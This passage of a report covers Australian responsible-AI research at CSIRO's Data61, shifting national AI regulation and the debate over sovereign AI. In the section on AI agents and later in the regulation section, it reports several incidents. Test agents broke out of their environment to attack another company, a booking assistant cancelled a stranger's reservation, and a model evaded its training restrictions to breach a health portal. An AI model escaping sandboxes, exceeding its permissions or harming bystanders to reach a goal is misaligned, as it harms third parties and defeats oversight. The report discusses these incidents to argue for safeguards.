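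This reply is only partly convincing. The bank was so large that the team had not yet written such instructions for all of it. Some of the metrics are easy to satisfy on paper, such as the percentage of AI roles that a company has defined. Others are hard to interpret, because a company that reports many AI incidents may have worse systems or may just be more honest. For checking compliance with the EU's AI Act, Lee and colleagues also proposed adding up the yes answers to 21 equally weighted questions. Users can choose the score at which "non-compliant" becomes "partial compliance".

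There is better evidence that the questions help people notice risks. In early 2023 the researchers interviewed the leaders of eight AI projects at an Australian national research organisation. The head of a drug discovery project had not considered the risks in agreements with universities over who owned the chemical formulas in their repositories until the interviewers raised them. Across the projects, accountability had the most medium and high risks, mainly because teams had not documented who was responsible for what. Participants sometimes found there were too many questions, and not all of the questions applied to projects at such an early stage, so the researchers linked each one to a stage of development.

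But Lee and colleagues were testing their own tool, and the scientists who tried it knew their projects thoroughly, which they acknowledged would be less common in business. They also did not compare these projects with similar ones that had not used the questions, or measure whether any harm was avoided. There is even less evidence for the catalogue. Lu and colleagues had collected practices that others recommended or used, and still planned to test the catalogue's usefulness in industrial projects.

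The figures on adoption are modest. More than 1,000 people downloaded the report on the investor framework in the week after its release, but only about 100 downloaded the toolkit that investors would need to apply the framework. Other researchers recognised the team's work, giving a distinguished paper award in 2022 to its earlier roadmap for software engineering in responsible AI, according to CSIRO's *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*.

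In December 2024, funders backed the new Responsible AI Research Centre in Adelaide to do more work of this kind.

### From AI systems to AI agents

By then the team was also working on AI agents, which use tools and other software to pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions. In 2025, Yue Liu, Lu, Zhu, Whittle and four colleagues published a separate catalogue of design patterns for agents built on foundation models, which are large AI models, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks.

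Lee and colleagues had already adapted the question bank to agents. They matched 13 questions to five components that developers can build in:

- a risk assessor that keeps working while the agent runs
- a recorder that logs what the agent does
- an explainer that gives the reasons for its results
- a guardrail that filters what goes into and comes out of the foundation model
- a registry of the outside tools and models that the agent uses

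Eleven of the questions came from existing frameworks, but the two about the registry did not, which suggests that those frameworks barely covered agents that use other people's tools. The design also moves some of the checking from developers to software that runs alongside the agent.

In August 2026 Zhu returned to the alignment problem that he and his colleagues had described five years earlier. His CSIRO article, *The decades‑old 'AI alignment problem' has finally become a reality* (2026), discusses a test in which OpenAI's agents had to solve cybersecurity problems, but broke out of the test environment and attacked another company that they inferred might hold the solutions. He also gave the everyday example of an Australian who asked a personal AI assistant to book gym classes. The gym's software did not enforce its own limits, so the assistant booked further ahead than the rules allowed.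 When asked to move its user up a waiting list, it cancelled someone else's reservation.

Zhu argued that adding rules may help but cannot be enough, because nobody can predict every route a capable agent might find. Even a clear rule works only if the agent recognises when it applies. In another test, Anthropic told its agents they were in a simulation but mistakenly gave them access to real systems. One model noticed signs that it might be on the open internet, reasoned that this could still be part of the exercise, and kept attacking.

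This argument also shows a limit of question banks. Asked whether they monitored the gym assistant for harmful outputs, its developers could have answered yes and still missed the problem, because a cancelled booking looks harmless unless the monitor knows whose booking it was. Zhu asked how much judgement should be built into the model, how much should come from a separate supervisory system, and whether the model's maker should control that system. According to the article's subheading, alignment "cannot depend on one AI becoming perfectly trustworthy". He and his colleagues gave a similar reason in 2021 for combining several safeguards.

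## Whittle on AI regulation and on building AI in Australia

No company had to use Data61's patterns or questions. While Whittle's colleagues were writing them, the federal government was deciding whether to make such precautions compulsory. It proposed binding rules for high-risk AI in 2024, dropped them in 2025 and announced different ones in 2026. In the same period, researchers and companies argued over whether Australia should build its own AI models or keep relying on American ones. Whittle warned about AI's risks while he was director, but his main statement on building AI in Australia dates from 2026, after he had left CSIRO.

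### Two changes of course

The Australian Government consulted on "safe and responsible AI" from 1 June to 4 August 2023. It concluded in its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) that existing laws probably did not do enough to prevent harm before it happened. It planned to introduce a voluntary safety standard straight away while it worked out mandatory safeguards for "high-risk settings", where harm can be difficult or impossible to reverse. Low-risk uses would stay largely free of new rules.

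In September 2024, the Australian Government released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard and a paper proposing mandatory guardrails, or legally binding duties, for AI in high-risk settings (Australian Government, 2024). The paper proposed ten guardrails and several options for turning them into law, according to Gradient Institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard*. The public had four weeks to respond.

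Gradient Institute, a partner in the Responsible AI Network, contributed to both documents, and its chief executive, Bill Simpson-Young, sat on the government's temporary expert group. Data61's contribution is less clear. The National AI Centre was part of Data61 until two months before the release, so some work on the Standard may have begun there, but Data61's researchers did not necessarily do it.

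In November 2024 a Senate committee supported binding rules for AI. Its first recommendation, in Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), was a single new law for high-risk AI across the economy. The law would define high risk by general principles and list examples, including general-purpose models and AI that affects people's rights at work. A system that ranks job applicants would probably have counted as high-risk.

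The government did not pass such a law. In December 2025 it confirmed in its National AI Plan that Australia would rely on existing laws, as Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025) reported. Ayres denied that this was light regulation, arguing that regulators could already enforce those laws in their own sectors. The government also planned to spend $29.9 million on an AI Safety Institute in the industry department to test new AI systems.

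That position lasted about seven months. In a speech on 15 July 2026, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory Australian AI Standards. The law firm White & Case told clients in its *Australian AI Update* (2026) that this reversed the earlier policy. Its account of the speech mostly covered data centres' use of energy and water, and artists' copyright.

Detailed safety duties followed on 10 November, after a security breach. In June an OpenAI model had evaded its restrictions during training and broken into a health statistics portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government only in September, by writing to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident, as Xinhua's *Australia to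 introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists what AI companies would have to do:

- maintain security controls throughout development and use
- identify and reduce the major risks of their models
- tell the government about cybersecurity incidents
- allow independent assessment of their models
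- publish and keep to a safety and security framework
- adapt as the rules change with the technology

A new regulator would be able to impose heavy penalties. The government expected to introduce the legislation in early 2027, so these duties were not yet law at the end of 2026.

They also apply to fewer organisations than the 2024 proposals. The guardrails were meant to cover anyone who developed or used AI in a high-risk setting, whereas the new duties fall on "frontier" companies, which build the most advanced models. The guardrails would probably have covered a recruitment firm with a biased ranking system, but the duties announced in November would not.

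### Guidance or law

Most respondents to the 2023 consultation agreed that voluntary commitments were not enough for systems that could cause harm. Industry groups preferred to amend or clarify existing laws, while consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new ones, perhaps a single AI Act like the European Union's.

Some campaigners for binding rules did not want an AI Act either. *Safe and Responsible AI* (2023), by the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, called frameworks such as the AI Ethics Principles "admirable, but fundamentally ineffective and unenforceable". But the group saw little need for laws specifically about AI. It cited Robodebt, a government scheme that used automated calculations to claim unlawful debts from welfare recipients. The scheme did obvious harm without using AI, so a law limited to AI would not have covered it. The group wanted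 better-funded regulators and stronger privacy rights. It also wanted people to have a right to bring their own cases, because regulators can fail to act, and a ban on some uses of AI, such as social scoring, in which a government rates people by their behaviour.

In its *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023), Reset.Tech Australia, a policy group that works on digital threats to democracy, looked at how softer rules had worked for social media. It reported that only eight platforms had signed the voluntary misinformation code and that Telegram was not one of them. Industry had also drafted eight online safety codes. The eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, sent back the first versions, then accepted six revised codes and rejected two, which it began to write itself.

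This is good evidence against codes that companies can decline to sign. It is weaker evidence against letting industry write the first draft, because the safety codes improved after a regulator with legal powers rejected them. Reset.Tech replied that the back-and-forth wasted everyone's time and left small firms dependent on the large platforms that led the drafting.

The case for voluntary guidance rests on cost and uncertainty. Some of those consulted in 2023 warned that rigid rules might not work as intended once the technology changed. *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024), from the American technology think tank ITIF, objected that the government should first decide what it wanted to achieve in each sector, and should regulate risks backed by evidence instead of public fears. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic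 adviser, recommended against the guardrails in August 2025 because it thought existing laws, which apply whatever the technology, were less likely to discourage innovation. Unlike a penalty, guidance also helps firms that want to behave well but do not know how.

Electronic Frontiers Australia and the Productivity Commission both preferred existing law, for very different reasons. The weakness in both positions is that nobody knows how well existing law works for AI. The legal scholars Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) pointed out in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* that courts had heard almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination or consumer law. They also argued that liability is hard to assign when a system acts partly on its own and nobody can easily explain why. After the Medicare breach, the review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting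 of such incidents, which suggests that existing law had not clearly required OpenAI to report this one.

### What Whittle said about AI's risks

In late March 2023, technology leaders including Elon Musk called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. At a Sydney conference that week, Whittle warned that systems such as ChatGPT could reproduce discrimination in their training data, and that writing malicious code no longer took much expertise because "you can now do it with ChatGPT", InnovationAus reported.

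He was much less worried about extreme outcomes. In The Brilliant's *Jon Whittle versus AI*, he said there was "absolutely no evidence" that AI would threaten humanity's existence in the near future. He added that he "wouldn't hook up today's AI to the nuclear codes". The profile is undated, but it describes him as director and mentions a Valentine's Day poem by ChatGPT, so it appeared between 2023 and 2025.

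In the same profile he complained that economics largely drove the design of AI, and said, "Let's put social responsibility first." The remedy he described was education rather than regulation. Computing students typically took one separate ethics subject and forgot it, he said, so universities should teach ethics in nearly every subject.

Whittle gave his fullest account of what responsible AI use requires in a 2023 essay for ATSE. He divided the risks into those from using AI, those from how people develop it, and those to society as a whole. He also treated responsibility as a matter of degree, crediting ChatGPT's makers for having worked to reduce its bias while noting that some remained. He recommended that organisations have people check critical decisions, keep a backup so that critical systems do not depend on AI alone, and quarantine new AI features until they have worked responsibly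 in the field. He compared responsible AI to a chain, in which one weak link is enough to make the whole system fail.

These are all things an organisation can choose to do. Whittle does not appear to have said publicly whether Australia should make any of them compulsory, perhaps because he ran part of a government agency while ministers were still deciding. Zhu, not Whittle, represented Australia on the expert panel for the International AI Safety Report, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025). The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations.

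Most of Whittle's examples involved people misusing AI or systems repeating the faults in their data. In the Medicare breach, however, the model got past its restrictions by itself. His remark about the nuclear codes comes closest to this case, because it concerned what people should allow an AI system to access.

### Building, adapting or controlling

Sovereign AI capability means a country's ability to build, run or control the AI it depends on. Australia has three main options. It could train a foundation model from scratch, fine-tune a foreign model by training it further on Australian data, or use foreign models largely as they are and control only the data and the computers that run them.

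| Option | What Australia would control | What it would still need from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Build a model | The training data, the model and how it runs | Chips |
| Adapt a foreign model | The extra training and, if it holds a copy, how the model runs | The original model, newer versions and chips |
| Control data and computing | Where the data stay and where models run | Models and chips |

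CSIRO published a report on foundation models in March 2024, with Stefan Hajkowicz as lead author. At least 125 such models existed worldwide, 73 per cent of them from the United States and 15 per cent from China, according to CSIRO (2024). Hajkowicz saw potential in adapting the technology to Australian industries. CSIRO attributed more than 140,000 medical misdiagnoses a year to human error, and Hajkowicz suggested that a healthcare model could reduce that number.

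Elanor Huntington, the CSIRO executive responsible for digital research, said that fine-tuning an existing model was cheaper and faster than building one, but that "using foreign models poses security and reliability risks" and the resulting tools might not suit Australian culture or benefit Australian workers. She called for an "integrated approach" without choosing between building and adapting.

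CSIRO also defined sovereignty in two different ways that year. It told the Senate committee that sovereign capability meant meeting the country's needs "in the absence of any inputs sourced from other countries". Australia could not meet that standard while it imported its chips. In the March report, CSIRO said a model need not come from Australia, provided the country could manage how people used it and cope if its owner withdrew it or raised the price. The second definition is more useful because a government can plan to meet it.

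Parliament of Australia's *Developing the AI industry in Australia* includes rough costs that CSIRO gave the committee. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $450,000. Training a model like those behind ChatGPT might take 10,000 chips, or 1,250 servers, which would cost $563 million, or close to $1 billion with other costs included. Fine-tuning might take 50 servers and cost about $100 million in all.

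The estimates suggest that building a model costs about ten times as much as adapting one, but they are not quite comparable. Fifty servers at that price cost $22.5 million, so other costs make up more than three-quarters of the estimate for fine-tuning a model and less than half of the estimate for building one. If only servers are counted, building costs 25 times as much as fine-tuning.

Some witnesses thought a model was worth building anyway. Anton van den Hengel, an AI researcher at the University of Adelaide, told the committee that the main gain would be infrastructure for an AI industry, with the model "a subsidiary benefit". He wanted the government to support private companies instead of building the model itself. The Australian Research Data Commons, which supports research data infrastructure, warned that a model too weak to compete would not deliver the benefits. The committee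 sided with the Productivity Commission. It advised against a government-backed general-purpose model and recommended more support for sovereign capability in specialised models and applications.

The third option also has supporters. An article published by CEDA, the economic policy think tank, recommended running models in Australia under Australian law, with some fine-tuning, instead of "replicating every layer". But American companies would own much of the computing hardware, and the US government can put pressure on them wherever their data centres are.

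### Whittle's argument in 2026

While he was director, Whittle talked about Australian AI mainly in terms of research and its uses. He told The Brilliant that the country was strong in computer vision, robotics and environmental applications such as predicting the path of bushfires, but lagged in creating start-ups. That assessment fits the committee's advice to specialise better than the idea of building a national foundation model.

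By 2026 Whittle ran a private AI company and was making a broader argument. He gave a joint talk with Simon Kriss, chief executive of Sovereign Australia AI, which builds local models. *Sovereign AI* (Whittle and Kriss, 2026) divided sovereignty into six layers: data, foundation models, inference (running a model to answer requests), agents, responsible AI and applications. A weakness in any layer undermines the rest, so a company that keeps its data in Australia but sends them through a foreign model has less control than it thinks. This closely resembles the image of a chain that Whittle used three years earlier.

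They argued that reliance on foreign models exposes Australians to other governments' laws on access to data, to values that may differ from their own and to training data that nobody in Australia can inspect. These risks grow as AI systems begin to make decisions. Australia had been late to start building large language models, but they thought it could still compete in developing the next kinds of AI. Their examples included neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logic, and world models, which predict how an environment will change. They therefore wanted early investment in local skills, models and agent platforms.

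The published versions of the talk, including ADAPT's *Why AI sovereignty is becoming a full stack operating issue*, are summaries by the event's organiser and present the argument as a joint one, so it is uncertain how much of it was Whittle's. Kriss had already called for home-grown foundation models in *Scott Farquhar is wrong*, a reply to the chair of the Tech Council, and his company stood to gain from them. He accepted there that making chips might be out of Australia's reach. The six layers don't include chips, but if one weak layer undermines the whole, imported chips must do so too. Full sovereignty on these terms is impossible, so the practical question is which kinds of dependence are worth paying to remove.

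The risk materialised two months after the summary appeared, when the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing national security. The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* (2026) used the episode to argue that a "foreign off-switch" becomes a vulnerability once AI runs government services. The Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests* also called for investment in sovereign capability.

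### The case against building

The United States Studies Centre, a research centre at the University of Sydney, drew a different conclusion in *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI. Here’s why*. It argued that other countries had invested in national models without matching the best American or Chinese ones, and that performance matters most in work such as finding malware. It preferred investment in critical minerals, data centres and specialised data sets.

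In August, after the suspension, Merchant (2026) developed this case for the centre in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*. She cited an estimate that developing frontier AI would cost about US$500 billion. The most detailed Australian plan would cost up to $5 billion over five years, which she thought would buy a second-rate model with no strategic use. She argued that the Australian model would be too far behind to replace the best American ones if the United States cut them off, and that importing would be cheaper if it did not.

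She also rejected betting on a new kind of AI, an idea close to Whittle and Kriss's hope for the next race. She argued that a new method would probably still benefit whoever had the most computing power and talent, and that it might arrive too late to matter.

Merchant proposed instead that Australia negotiate a formal agreement with Washington, commitments from the leading AI companies, and guaranteed computing capacity from American data centre operators in Australia. In return, Australia could offer processed minerals, land and energy for training American models, and help with security testing. She acknowledged that none of these yet gave Australia the bargaining power it needed.

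Her argument is strong for tasks where a second-best model is useless, such as cyber defence against an attacker with a better one, but weaker for routine government work. An agency that uses AI to summarise documents could manage with an older model for months, and would mainly need one that nobody could switch off. Kriss's company had this kind of use in mind when it said it was not trying to compete directly with ChatGPT, as techpartner.news' *Sovereign Australia AI launches to bring LLM creation onshore* reported.

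But an agency could protect its continuity of service without an Australian-built model by downloading a publicly released foreign one, adapting it and running it on its own computers. Merchant accepted that this gives some protection against a sudden loss of access, though the copy would age and developers might stop releasing good models. Adapting a model therefore offers much of the continuity that building one would, at a fraction of the cost. The better arguments for building concern training data, national values and a local industry.

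In July 2026, Albanese adopted some of the language of sovereignty, warning against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies", according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. But his policy was closer to Merchant's than to Whittle's. One task of his new office is to "unlock AI training in Australia", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, and OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre outside Sydney. Anna-Maria Arabia, who leads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, said in November that copyright licensing was the main obstacle to training models in Australia. The government has ruled out an exemption that would let AI companies train on Australian works without permission.
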